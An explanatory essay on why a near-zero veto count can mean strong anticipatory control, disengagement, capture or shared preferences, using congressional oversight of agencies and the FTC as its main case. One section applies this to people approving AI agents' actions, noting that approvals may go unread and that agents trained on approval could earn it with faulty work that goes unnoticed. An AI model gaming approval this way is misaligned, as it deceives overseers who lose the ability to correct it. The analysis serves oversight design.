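# When Vetoes Are Rare: Telling Strong Anticipatory Control from a Disengaged or Captured Principal

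## Why can a near-zero veto count mean either strong control or none?

In many organisations, one party drafts a decision and another can refuse it. A legislature sends bills to a president, executives bring plans to a company board, and office staff ask a manager to approve purchases. Political scientists have argued since at least the 1930s about how much control the second party really has when it rarely refuses anything.

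Every purchase request in the manager's department needs her signature, and last year she signed all of them. She is the principal, the person or body with the right to approve or reject requests. (Economists use the word more broadly, for anyone who delegates a task.) The proposer is whoever drafts the request, which may be a person, an agency or a piece of software. A veto is the formal rejection of a submitted request, so her veto count for the year is zero.

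If a manager rejects almost no spending requests, her staff may know that she turns down first-class rail tickets, so nobody asks for one. This is anticipatory control, in which her preferences shape the requests before they reach her because the staff expect her to reject the bad ones. She may instead be disengaged, signing the whole batch from her phone on Friday afternoon without examining the requests closely enough to find those she would reject. A third possibility is capture, in which a principal still examines proposals but its judgement has come to follow the interests of the proposer or of a third party. For example, she may read every line but, after years of friendly lunches with a supplier, have come to accept the supplier's idea of a fair price. Finally, the staff may share her preferences. If they are as careful with money as she is, they would submit the same requests even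 if nobody reviewed them.

Her clean record depends on two quantities. The objectionable share is the fraction of submitted requests that she would reject if she understood them fully. The catch probability is the chance that she vetoes an objectionable request. The veto rate is the product of the two, so it falls to zero if either does. Disengagement lowers the catch probability. Anticipatory control and shared preferences keep the objectionable share low by influencing what staff choose to submit. Capture also lowers the objectionable share, but it does so by shifting her standard to accept the same requests, so she would approve them even with perfect information.

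### Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described the logic of anticipatory control in 1937. He observed that most influence changes what people do without any visible sign of it, because the person being influenced predicts how the other party will react and acts accordingly.

Friedrich's example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When someone asked Crowe in private how much public opinion affected foreign policy, he said he knew of only one instance, a dispute over Venezuela, in which the Office had been obliged to change course. This implied that public opinion mattered very little. Friedrich thought Crowe had counted the wrong thing. Officials deliberated almost daily about how the public or Parliament would take a given move, and by guessing correctly they avoided having to back down. Friedrich also cited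 the foreign secretary, Grey, who hesitated to make Britain's position clear before the war in 1914. Grey feared the reaction of the Liberal public and believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it would fight beside France and Russia. Crowe bitterly opposed this hesitation, yet he did not count it as a case of public opinion affecting policy in his own ministry.

From this Friedrich drew the rule that where we see a person or group force the reversal of one or more decisions, their influence is likely to permeate the whole setting. He later devoted a chapter of *Man and His Government* to this idea and to influence in general.

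Friedrich's rule is narrower than the loose version, "people adjust to what they expect", because it needs at least one reversal to start from. If the manager sent back one request three years ago and none after that, the rule gives some reason to think her staff have been adjusting to her ever since. If she has never sent anything back, the rule doesn't apply. Even the single veto is weak evidence on its own, because she may have read carefully three years ago and stopped reading last spring. The phrase "likely to permeate" also doesn't specify how strong the effect is.

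Influence of this kind doesn't show up in a count of rejections because it happens before anything is submitted. Suppose a member of staff has ten ideas for things to buy. He drops three because he expects the principal to refuse them, trims two others to a price he thinks she will accept, and submits seven. The record begins with those seven, which her preferences have already shaped. Under anticipatory control, a veto usually means that the proposer misjudged her or was trying his luck, so the better he knows her, the fewer vetoes there will be. A count of vetoes is therefore closer to a count of the proposer's mistakes than to a measure of the principal's power.

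People who count approvals make the opposite mistake. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes a president who submits to Congress only bills that a majority is likely to accept. All his bills pass, and a naive observer credits him with power over Congress. He may have none, since he has been adjusting his demands to suit Congress.

### Abdication, or a club behind the door

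The same ambiguity runs through a long dispute about the US Congress and the federal agencies to which it has delegated much of the work of making rules. Nothing happens in the manager's department until she signs, whereas an agency typically acts first and its decision stands unless Congress responds. A law that undoes an agency's decision is called an override. It has to pass both chambers and survive a possible presidential veto, so the political scientist McCubbins points out in *Abdication or Delegation?* that an agency can be safe if it pleases just one chamber or the president. An absence of overrides may therefore mean that Congress objects but can't act, an explanation that doesn't apply to the manager's clean record.

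One answer was that Congress had disengaged. Postell (2019), in *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation*, calls this the abdication hypothesis and reports that it was the standard explanation among political scientists until fairly recently. On this account, members of Congress care more about re-election than about policy. By delegating, they can take credit for a popular goal and leave unelected officials to take the blame for the costs, and they are relatively indifferent to what the officials then decide. Other critics gave reasons why even a conscientious member would not oversee those officials. McCubbins cites Louis Fisher's argument that oversight benefits everyone, so no single member gains much by doing the work, and that government has grown too complex to oversee effectively.

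James Q. Wilson, the political scientist who edited *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), wrote that regulatory agencies operate "with substantial autonomy" and that neither the White House nor Congress closely scrutinizes or carefully controls their policies. He did not mean that industry had captured the agencies. According to the reference site Contemporary Thinkers' entry on the book, he had sent students out to test economic theories of how agencies behave, especially capture theory, because he thought those theories were misguided.

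The evidence for agency autonomy was that Congress seemed to pay the agencies little attention. It seldom held oversight hearings or public investigations, and it usually gave agency budgets and appointments only perfunctory consideration. Its members often knew strikingly little about what the agencies did. It is natural to infer from this that the agencies were acting independently.

Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), attacked the inference that rare oversight means agencies are autonomous. They asked what an observer would see if agencies were already doing what Congress wanted. Appropriations subcommittees would reward agencies that served members' constituents. Committees would influence appointments while the administration was still choosing a candidate, so the confirmation hearing would be a formality. Staff would monitor agencies regularly but informally.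 Because hearings and investigations are expensive, Congress would save them for agencies that got out of hand. The threat would be a "club behind the door", and the better it worked, the less often Congress would need to use it. An observer who missed these incentives would see rare, superficial and apparently haphazard oversight, as those who believed agencies were autonomous had.

Statisticians and economists call this situation observational equivalence. Two explanations predict the same data, so we cannot tell from the data which is right. At this point in their argument, Weingast and Moran claimed only that rare hearings were "also consistent" with control. They therefore needed other evidence, which they took from the Federal Trade Commission's caseload.

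Showing that silence does not prove neglect does not justify treating silence as a sign of control. According to student notes on his article, Terry Moe made a related objection to the "congressional dominance" school. He argued that its theories assume control and then illustrate how it might work, which shows that control is possible but not that it exists. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies because they carry an implicit threat of legislation. That may well be right, but if frequent hearings are read as control in action, and rare hearings as control so complete that it needs no action, then no number of hearings could count as evidence against control.

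The exchange that followed in the letters column of *Regulation*, the magazine that had published Weingast and Moran, shows how little can be concluded from the record of oversight alone. Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution, whose book the two had elsewhere treated as typical of the rival view, protested that his side had never claimed that Congress fails to oversee agencies. He agreed that Congress had not used its oversight devices rigorously for most of the 1970s, and attributed this to the committees' belief that the commission was performing well. He also wrote that the commission had mostly stayed within what it saw as the will of Congress. He was describing both a satisfied principal and a proposer who watches the principal, and saw no need to choose between them. Weingast and Moran replied that they could agree with him on this point. Both sides accepted that there had been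 little oversight, but they still disagreed about what determined the agency's policies.

The abdication view has a weakness unrelated to counting hearings. Postell notes that members of Congress consistently try to influence agencies and that agencies frequently respond to their wishes, neither of which fits a legislature that does not care. This weakens abdication as a general account, but it does not establish the opposite extreme, since Congress can pay attention to one agency and neglect another. More than thirty years after Weingast and Moran, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2013), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, still found progress on the question elusive, which they attributed to competing theoretical predictions and severe difficulties in measuring influence. They resorted to surveying federal executives.

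Reformers who believed agencies were out of control wanted to give Congress more tools, such as the power to veto a proposed rule without passing a new law. Weingast and Moran argued that if agencies were already following the committees that oversaw them, such tools would change little and might make things worse by tying agencies even closer to a few unrepresentative members. The manager's employer faces a similar choice about whether to require a second signature, which would help if the manager is not reading but would add only paperwork if her staff have already dropped everything she would refuse.

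### What anticipation needs in order to work

Anticipatory control and shared preferences are the hardest pair to tell apart, because in both cases good proposals arrive and the principal approves them. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate the difference with a sentry who levels his gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. The man halts. The sentry exercised power if the man stopped because he feared the gun, but not if the man is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped for an unarmed one. The difference depends on what would have happened without the threat, which for the manager means what her staff would buy if the company no longer required her signature.

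The same authors listed what a threat needs before it can change anybody's behaviour, and the list carries over well to vetoes:

- The proposer has to know what the principal wants. Staff who have no idea that she objects to first-class travel cannot avoid asking for it.
- Rejection has to hurt. If a refused request costs nothing and the proposer can resubmit it on Monday, there is little reason to hold it back.
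- It has to hurt more than giving up the idea would. Someone who badly wants the expensive laptop will ask anyway.
- The proposer has to believe that the veto would really come.

Disengagement weakens the last of these, but only once the proposer notices. Until then, a principal who has stopped reading proposals can still restrain proposers through her reputation. Bachrach and Baratz called something close to this the "rule of misanticipated reactions": a person grudgingly conforms to what he thinks another wants, then finds out that he misread the other's wishes or that the other never meant to punish him. Suppose staff keep censoring themselves for a manager who no longer reads what they send. The probability that she would catch an objectionable proposal is close to zero, but for now so is the share of proposals that are objectionable. Her department has both anticipatory control and disengagement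 until someone accidentally submits an outrageous proposal and sees that she approved it.

Once a proposer learns that the principal doesn't read proposals, anticipation works against her, because he correctly expects her to sign whatever he submits. Friedrich's mechanism works only if proposers have reason to worry about the principal's response. An auditor could check for this by planting a deliberately objectionable proposal to see whether she rejects it.

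But a principal who does not read everything has not necessarily disengaged. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which members of Congress look for misbehaviour themselves, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which they wait for aggrieved groups to complain. Similarly, the manager might skim the forms and rely on the accounts department to ring her when a price looks wrong. If accounts reliably does so before she signs, she will still veto bad requests, so the staff still have a reason not to send them. This arrangement fails if the people a bad purchase would hurt never hear about it, or if the supplier has befriended accounts as well.

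A principal can be captured even if it reads proposals diligently. McCubbins reports two reasons critics give for special interests' influence on regulators: officials depend on the industry for information and cooperation, and they have far less money than the industry to fight it with. These critics were mostly describing captured agencies, which are proposers in their dealings with Congress. But some described "iron triangles", in which congressional committees, agencies and interest groups all benefit one another, which makes the principal part of the problem. Dependence on information matters for any principal, because the proposer nearly always knows more about the proposal. A manager whose only source on laptop prices is the person requesting one may study every request carefully and still adopt that person's idea of a reasonable price.

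### People who approve the work of AI agents

The same question now arises with AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps. Developers often set it to ask a person for approval before it runs a command, changes a file or sends a message. The agent is then the proposer and the person is the principal. After a few weeks, the log may hold thousands of approvals and almost no refusals. An employer who wants to know whether anyone is really supervising the agent has the same problem as the auditor, because so few refusals could mean either strong control or none.

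Some of the conditions for anticipation seem different with AI agents. Requests can arrive faster than anyone could read them, which makes the principal more likely to disengage. An agent may also retain nothing from one task to the next, whereas a member of staff remembers the manager's last refusal and resents it. But the agent's developers may have trained it on human approvals, which would give it a kind of anticipation before it starts working for its principal. Such training rewards the approval itself, which an agent can earn with work that people want or with work whose faults they do not notice.

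## What does each explanation predict that the others do not?

Write r for the objectionable share of requests, c for the catch probability, and v for the share of all requests that the manager vetoes. If she never rejects a request she would have been happy with, then

v = r × c

Suppose two departments each submit 1,000 requests a year. Under careful review, two requests in a thousand are objectionable (r = 0.002) and the manager catches 90% of them (c = 0.9). Under careless review, one request in five is objectionable (r = 0.20) and the manager catches fewer than one in a hundred of them (c = 0.009). In both departments r × c = 0.0018, so each manager should veto 1.8 requests in an average year. The number of objectionable requests that get through is 1,000 × r × (1 − c), which is 0.2 a year under careful review and 198.2 under careless review.

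Suppose an auditor has one department's veto count and wants to know whether careful or careless review produced it. The standard method is to calculate the probability of that count under each kind of review and divide one by the other. The result is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the auditor should multiply the prior odds. If the requests are independent and r and c stay constant through the year, the probability of any count depends only on v and the number of requests. A year with no vetoes has a probability of about 16.5% under either kind of review, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for every other count. An auditor who started out undecided should therefore stay undecided. Ten more years of records wouldn't help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of v, which is the same for both departments.

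The count becomes useful once the auditor knows something about c. If the veto rate were above about 0.3%, a clean record over 1,000 requests would occur less than one time in twenty. So if the auditor has separate reasons to think that the manager catches at least half of what she would object to, a clean record suggests that r is below about 0.6%. But if c could be as low as 1%, the same record is compatible with an r of 30%.

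So the auditor needs evidence about r, about c, or about whether c affects r. The causal question separates anticipatory control, where r is low because staff expect the manager to catch bad requests, from shared preferences, where r would be just as low if c were zero. Under capture, r also depends on which of the manager's standards the auditor applies. It may be close to zero by the standard she holds after years of lunches with the supplier, but it may be 20% by the standard she held before.

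### What a proposer can get without ever drawing a veto

A principal who understands every proposal and finds nothing to reject may still not be getting what she wants. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows why with a model of local referendums. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or refuse. If they refuse, a fallback fixed by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows exactly what the voters want, so he proposes the largest budget that at least half of them prefer to the fallback, and it passes.

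The same thing can happen in the manager's department. Suppose she thinks the right travel budget is $50,000, her staff want $100,000, and last year's $20,000 will continue if she refuses their proposal. She judges a budget only by its distance from $50,000, so $80,000 is as bad for her as $20,000. Staff who know this ask for $79,000. She signs, because $79,000 is $29,000 away from what she wants and refusing would leave her $30,000 away. She read and understood the proposal and had the right to refuse it, but the budget is still 58% larger than the one she would have chosen.

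Her position gets worse as the fallback gets worse. If refusing would leave $40,000 in place, the most her staff can get is just under $60,000. If it would leave nothing, they can get almost $100,000. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Voters will approve more for a new bridge if the old one is in worse condition, and if it is bad enough they approve a sum that every one of them would like to reduce. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted that "zero-base" budgeting, in which a programme's funding lapses unless legislators renew it, would restrain spending. If legislators can't let a programme die, a fallback of zero strengthens the agency that writes the proposal.

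Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, applies this reasoning to legislatures and presidents, comparing legislators who look ahead with those who don't. In the travel example, staff who didn't look ahead would ask for $100,000. The manager would refuse, leaving them at $20,000 even though both sides would have preferred $60,000. Staff who look ahead never draw a veto, but the manager's veto power still affects what they ask for. Miller concludes that this influence comes entirely from their expecting her to use it.

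How much she gains from that influence depends on who can commit first. If she could convince her staff that she would sign only $50,000, they would submit $50,000, since they prefer it to the $20,000 fallback. But she would have to be ready to refuse $60,000, which she likes better than the fallback, and her staff may not believe that she would. The veto count is zero whether they submit $50,000 or $79,000.

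A low veto count can also come from proposers whom the veto doesn't affect. McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, distinguish three positions a proposer can be in, which are easy to translate into travel budgets:

- Staff who want $100,000 ask for $79,000, because the veto constrains them.
- Staff who want $65,000 ask for $65,000. The manager signs, and they would have asked for the same amount if she had no veto.
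- Staff who want to cut travel to $10,000 submit nothing, because no budget exists that both they and she prefer to $20,000.

An auditor who looks only at submitted proposals would miss the would-be cutters, even though only the veto is stopping them. McCarty and Poole stress how little the veto gives a president, since a constrained proposal leaves him no better off than the status quo. That is true when the outcome is compared with the fallback, but compared with what staff would have spent without needing a signature, the manager's veto has saved $21,000.

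If proposers are asking for the most the principal will accept, their proposals should change when the fallback changes, which neither shared preferences nor disengagement predicts. Staff who want what she wants would ask for $50,000 whether refusal meant $20,000 or $40,000, and staff who know she doesn't read would ask for $100,000 in either case. Romer and Rosenthal saw a possible test in Oregon, where a school district needed its voters' approval to spend more than an amount calculated from its 1916 spending and raised by 6% a year. They predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a small base in 1916 would be spending more in the 1970s, because their voters faced a worse fallback.

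All this assumes that the proposer knows where the limit is and that the game is played once. Miller points out that as proposers become less sure of the limit, they behave more and more like people who don't look ahead, and vetoes reappear. A president may also veto a bill he prefers to the status quo because he expects Congress to send him a better one. Congress may pass a popular bill hoping that he will veto it and look bad. The simple equation doesn't hold for these kinds of vetoes, because they depend on bargaining or publicity as well as on r and c.

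### Why a sensible principal may approve what she has not read

Romer and Rosenthal's voters understand the proposals they vote on, but the principal in Aghion and Tirole's (1997) *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* may understand very little. The paper separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, an agent investigates several possible projects and recommends one. Some projects would be very bad for the principal, so she would never pick one without information. She can also investigate, but that takes time. If she learns how the projects compare, she chooses her favourite. If she learns nothing and the agent has learned something, she approves his recommendation, so he has real authority.

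Her approval is rational as long as his favourite project is worth something to her on average. Aghion and Tirole call this average, as a fraction of what her own favourite would be worth, the congruence between them. Suppose her favourite would be worth 100, congruence is 0.7, she becomes informed 10% of the time and he becomes informed 80% of the time. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

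0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 60.4

If she refused everything she hadn't checked herself, she could expect only 10. She counts as disengaged, but it would be unfair to accuse her of neglecting her job.

In a simple version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and congruence is the probability that the principal and the agent prefer the same one. With congruence of 0.7, the objectionable share of the agent's recommendations is 0.3. The principal catches an objectionable recommendation when she is informed, which has probability 0.1, so she overrules 3% of his recommendations.

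Aghion and Tirole also work out how much effort the principal should put into investigating. The benefit of an extra unit of attention falls as congruence rises and as the agent becomes more diligent. With the numbers above it is worth 44, and if congruence were 0.95 it would be worth 24. So a principal reads less when she has good reason to trust the proposer, and short reading times alone don't show that anything is wrong. This also means that a low r can cause a low c, whereas in anticipatory control a high c causes a low r. Comparisons between departments are therefore hard to interpret. Anticipation would give closely supervised departments the best proposals, while sensible allocation of attention would direct the closest supervision to the departments with the worst, and the two effects could cancel out.

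Aghion and Tirole's agent doesn't anticipate the principal as the manager's staff do. He recommends his own favourite however likely she is to investigate, because he loses only that project if she overrules him. More attention from her makes him work less, since his research is wasted whenever she decides for herself. They contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance which action is wrong and closer checking improves behaviour. Whether more review would lower r therefore depends on the type of work. More review should deter first-class tickets, but it could discourage staff from looking for a better supplier.

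An uninformed principal can still have some control. Aghion and Tirole note that if the agent can produce verifiable evidence, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the projects that would harm her. A manager who spends ten seconds on each form but never signs one without three written quotes attached may have more control than her reading time suggests.

### Would the proposals change if her preferences did?

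Staff who want to spend $65,000 will submit the same budget with or without a veto. To distinguish this kind of agreement from control, we need an account of power that doesn't depend on anyone visibly exercising it. The political scientist Robert Dahl's conditions for power included a positive action by the powerful party and a demonstrable connection between that party and the person influenced. In *Some questions about the concept of power*, Nagel (1968) objected that these two conditions exclude influence through anticipated reactions, which Friedrich's rule describes. Under Dahl's conditions, a manager whose staff dropped every bad idea before she saw it would have no power over them, because she did nothing.

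Nagel later defined power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. This definition is useful here because the manager's preferences can closely match her staff's requests for several reasons. Under anticipatory control, her preferences cause the requests. Under capture, her staff or a third party shapes her preferences. Under shared preferences, neither has to cause the other, and both may come from something else, such as a frugal company culture.

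Suppose the manager came to dislike conferences, and her staff knew it. Under anticipatory control, requests for conferences should stop. If staff had merely happened to agree with her before, the requests would keep coming, and she would now object to them.

This experiment could still mislead an auditor who wants to know what the *veto* contributes. Devoted staff might stop asking for conferences only because they want to please her. She would then have power under Nagel's definition, because her preferences would be causing their requests, but the requests would be just as good if the company stopped requiring her signature. To attribute the result to the veto, the auditor also has to know what staff would submit if she couldn't refuse.

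The philosopher Brian Barry drew a related distinction between power and luck, which Lukes and Haglund (2005) explain and then criticise in *Power and Luck*. Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try, and power as how much opposition you could overcome. Suppose 99% of requests suit the manager. If 95% would have suited her without a veto, most of her success is luck and the veto adds 4 percentage points. If only 40% would have suited her, the veto adds 59 points. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests tend to coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but not more powerful for that reason.

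Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, defined power by asking what an actor could get if everyone else's preferences were different. For the manager, this means imagining new staff who love first-class travel. If they soon learn not to ask for it, she has control. If they request first-class tickets and she approves them, her earlier record was due to her old staff's preferences. This test differs from changing the manager's own preferences, and real cases of it are often easier to find because staff turnover is common.

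Dowding argued that some groups are "systematically lucky", because the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. Capitalists were his main example, although he allowed that politicians may also fear that businessmen would intervene. Lukes and Haglund replied that capitalists constrain politicians just by doing normal business, since a government's electoral prospects depend on how capitalists behave. They added that when outcomes keep matching someone's interests, chance is not a plausible explanation, and we should ask what maintains the match.

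Their objection matters for vetoes because a manager whose staff fear her also gets what she wants without trying. The relevant comparison is therefore with a department where she has no veto, not a week when she doesn't use it. The objection also complicates the shared-preferences explanation. Aghion and Tirole mention that a principal might raise congruence through recruitment, training and career design. If the manager has spent ten years hiring frugal people, she deserves some credit for their frugal requests. Removing her veto would still not change what those people submit, at least until somebody else does the hiring.

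### When review has lapsed but staff still fear it

So far c has stood for two things that can differ, the manager's actual chance of catching a bad request and the chance her staff believe she has. Their belief determines how many bad requests arrive, and her actual chance determines what share of those she catches. Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, describe Friedrich's rule as the claim that how far people comply depends on how they expect power to be used, as distinct from how it is actually used.

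Expectations can outlast the behaviour that produced them. Samuel and Zelditch say people acquire them through direct experience, reports from others and socialisation into a tradition, among other ways. A new member of staff may therefore avoid first-class tickets because a colleague warned him about the manager, and the colleague may have heard about her from someone who has since retired. Samuel and Zelditch also expect power to become stable over time unless something outside disturbs it, and to become less visible, with fewer threats and penalties. They present these claims as intuitions from their own observations, which their theory is meant to explain, so the claims are not evidence of how often review lapses unnoticed or how long the fear survives.

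Suppose the manager from the careful department stops reading, and her staff don't know. The share of requests that are objectionable stays at 0.002, but the probability that she catches one falls to 0.009. She can now expect to issue 0.018 vetoes a year, or about one every 55 years. She approves roughly two objectionable requests a year, so the company has lost very little so far.

A clean year is now about 98% probable, compared with 16.5% when she was reading. A clean year is therefore useful evidence that she has stopped reading only if the auditor knows that r hasn't changed. Her staff may have learned her limits better, which would lower r. If r had fallen to 0.0002 and she still caught 90% of bad requests, a clean year would be about 84% probable. The decline in visible power that Samuel and Zelditch expect in a settled relationship would therefore look almost the same to the auditor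 as a manager who has stopped reading.

Her staff are in a better position to find out. When one of them submits a request he knows to be objectionable, she is about ten times as likely to approve it if she isn't reading as if she is. If he tells his colleagues that she approved it, r may climb from 0.002 towards 0.20. At 0.20, objectionable approvals would have risen from about two a year to 198, and expected vetoes from 0.018 to 1.8. An auditor who watched only the vetoes might conclude that she had started to supervise more closely.

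Even before anyone finds out, her control is limited because her staff are following what they believe she wants. If her preferences change and she doesn't tell anyone, she will issue no vetoes to correct her staff, and they will keep serving her old preferences.

### The predictions side by side

The table shows what each of the four explanations predicts for six kinds of evidence. It also covers the case in which review has lapsed but staff still fear it. Each entry describes a pure case.

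| Evidence | Anticipatory control | Disengagement | Capture | Shared preferences | Lapsed review, still feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of proposals | Within her limits, often close to them | Follows the proposer's wishes, including much she would reject | Fits her present standard but not her earlier one | Close to her ideal, even where she would accept worse | Within the limits staff believe she has |
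| Changes before submission | Staff trim or drop ideas because of her | None on her account | Few, because her standard has moved instead | Few, because first drafts already suit her | Staff still trim and drop ideas |
| Time spent per item | Enough to find faults, or reliable help from others | Too little to find faults | Can be ample | Can be long or short | Too little to find faults |
| Surprise change in her preferences | Some vetoes, then proposals move | Proposals stay put and she vetoes almost nothing | Her approvals still follow the captor's interests | Proposals stay put, and she vetoes them if she reads | Proposals move only if staff hear of the change |
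| Planted proposal | She rejects it | She approves it | She approves it if it serves the captor | She rejects it only if she reads | She approves it |
| Signs of capture | None expected | None needed | Her standard drifts towards the captor's | Agreement without drift | None expected |

No single row separates all the explanations. If the manager rejects a planted proposal, she was probably reading, but her staff may still have been sending good requests because they agreed with her. If she approves it, the auditor learns about c but still doesn't know whether the real requests are any good. Evidence of trimmed drafts would help there, because it bears on whether her preferences affect what staff submit. But staff who trim their drafts to suit her would leave the same evidence whether she still reads requests or has stopped.

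More than one explanation can be true at once. Shared preferences explain a low r but do not determine c, so a frugal staff may work for a manager who reads every request or for one who reads none. A manager may also be captured on laptops, where the supplier takes her to lunch, and disengaged on stationery. An auditor who pools all the requests she receives would then average over these differences, and would do better to test each kind of purchase separately.

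## Do the proposals follow the principal's stated positions?

An auditor who has the requests as well as the veto count can compare the requests with the manager's stated positions. If her staff write with her in mind, their requests should fit her positions and change when her positions do. This content test is easy to run badly, because a request she has already approved tends to look like something she wanted.

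### How to run the comparison

The auditor should write down the manager's positions before her staff draft the requests he is going to judge. If he asks her afterwards, she may describe a policy that happens to fit everything she signed. A statement like "spend carefully" won't help him much, so he should ask for amounts and for choices between hypothetical requests, such as sending two people to a conference or replacing the printer. For each kind of spending, he should ask both what she would choose herself and what is the worst request she would still sign. If nobody asked her at the time, he can use memos, speeches or votes that are older than the requests.

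He then takes every request from the period, or a random sample, because the ones people remember would mostly be the scandals. He removes names, dates and the manager's decision, and gives the requests to two people who score them separately. A scorer who knows the manager approved a request will tend to look for reasons why it suited her. If the two scorers often disagree, the positions are probably too vague to test anything.

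The scores also need a baseline, because most requests in most companies are sensible and will fit most managers' positions fairly well. One solution is to show the scorers the positions of four unnamed managers and ask which manager each request suits best. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. If the scorers pick the right manager 60% of the time, the requests have something to do with her in particular and are not just good sense.

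So far the auditor has measured closeness, meaning how near the requests are to the manager's positions. He should separately measure movement, meaning whether the requests change when her positions change. Suppose she signs for both the sales and research departments, and her preferred travel budget for each changes from year to year.

| Year | Her preferred budget | Sales asks for | Research asks for |
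|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $58,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $45,000 | $53,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 | $60,000 | $68,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 | $40,000 | $48,000 | $50,000 |

Research asks for the same amount every year, whatever she wants, and misses her preferred budget by $6,250 on average. Sales asks for $8,000 more than she wants every year, so its requests rise and fall with her preferences, dollar for dollar. An auditor who looked only at the average gap would conclude that she had more influence over research, but these figures show no sign that she influences research's requests at all.

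Closeness therefore can't rule out shared preferences, since the research staff may simply like a $50,000 budget. Movement is harder to explain by shared preferences, but a bad quarter might make both the manager and the sales staff want to cut travel, and their figures would then fall together without either influencing the other. The auditor can look for changes that affected only the manager, and check whether her position changed before the requests did. He should also check whether she had replaced the sales team with people who agree with her, because her hiring would then explain why the requests follow her positions. If her positions never changed during the period, he can't check whether the requests move with them.

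### Proposals at the edge of what she would accept

The auditor can now use the answer to the second question, about the worst request the manager would still sign. The manager who wants $50,000, and would be left with $20,000 if she refused, will sign a request for just under $80,000. If budgets from several teams in that position cluster between $75,000 and $79,000, with almost none above $80,000, the staff probably want more than she does and are stopping where they expect her to refuse. If the budgets cluster around $50,000, the staff may be anticipating her very cautiously, or they may want what she wants. Requests far from what she wants can therefore be better evidence of anticipation than requests close to it.

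A change in her preferred budget can help here too. With a fallback of $20,000, her limit is twice her preferred budget minus $20,000. If she starts to prefer $45,000 instead of $50,000, the limit falls from $80,000 to $70,000. Staff who ask for as much as they can get will then cut their request by $10,000, staff who are trying to give her what she wants will cut it by $5,000, and staff who ignore her won't cut it. The auditor needs to know the fallback to make this calculation, and he should be careful if it changed in the same year.

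Clustering doesn't show that she still reads the requests, since staff may be stopping at a limit that she no longer enforces. Requests can also cluster for reasons unrelated to her limit. If flights to the annual trade fair cost $78,000, for example, requests would cluster at that amount anyway. Comparing her department with others whose managers have different limits would help to separate these cases.

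### The Federal Trade Commission and its subcommittee

Weingast and Moran ran a test of this kind on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces much of US antitrust and consumer protection law. In the 1970s the FTC sued the country's largest oil producers and cereal manufacturers, and investigated insurers, used-car dealers and undertakers. It also tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children (the "kid-vid" case). By 1979 it had a reputation as the typical runaway agency, which made it a good place to look for hidden control. The full version of the research, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), tested the theory that agencies act independently against the theory that Congress controls them.

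Weingast and Moran treated the Senate's Subcommittee on Consumer Affairs as the principal. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a set of student notes on the paper, explains the choice. Members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they join the committees that matter most to their voters, and each committee has a near-monopoly over its own subject. The subcommittee's preferences, especially its chairman's, should therefore matter more to the agency than those of the whole Senate.

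To measure those preferences, Weingast and Moran used ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal advocacy group that scores each member of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often he or she votes its way. Because the ratings cover many subjects, Weingast and Moran tested whether they predicted votes on FTC issues. A senator's ADA rating alone correctly predicted 82% of individual votes, and higher-rated senators were more likely to vote for an activist commission. How impressive that figure is depends on how one-sided the votes were. If three-quarters of the votes had gone the same way, someone without the ratings could have been right 75% of the time by always guessing the winning side.

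They measured policy by the mix of cases the FTC brought under its various laws. A commission that wanted to please consumer activists should bring a larger share of its cases under newer consumer laws, such as the Truth-in-Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose the cost of credit. It should bring a smaller share under the laws that had kept it busy in the 1950s and early 1960s, including the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses, and the laws on fur, wool and textile labels.

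This design follows several of the steps above. An outside group produced the ratings for its own purposes, and anyone can see which law a case falls under, so neither measure depended on someone's opinion of whether the FTC was obedient. But ratings and shares of cases are in different units, so the study could measure movement but not closeness. We can't tell from it whether the commission brought the mix of cases the subcommittee liked best or the worst mix the subcommittee would accept.

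The estimates cover 1964 to 1976. In years when the subcommittee's members had higher ADA ratings, a larger share of the FTC's cases fell under the Truth-in-Lending Act. Weingast and Moran describe this relationship as strongly positive, and they found a similar one with the chairman's rating. As they had predicted, Robinson-Patman and labelling cases moved in the opposite direction. They concluded that the subcommittee had substantial and regular influence over the FTC.

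### The turnover of 1977 and the clash of 1979

After the 1976 election, the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it the year before. Members' average service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7. The chairman, Frank Moss, and the vice-chairman, Philip Hart, who had both championed consumer laws, were among those who left.

Between 1977 and 1979, the subcommittee's average ADA rating fell from 57 to 26, and its chairman's fell from 50 to 32. The average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The subcommittee went from 11 points above the Senate average to 12 points below it.

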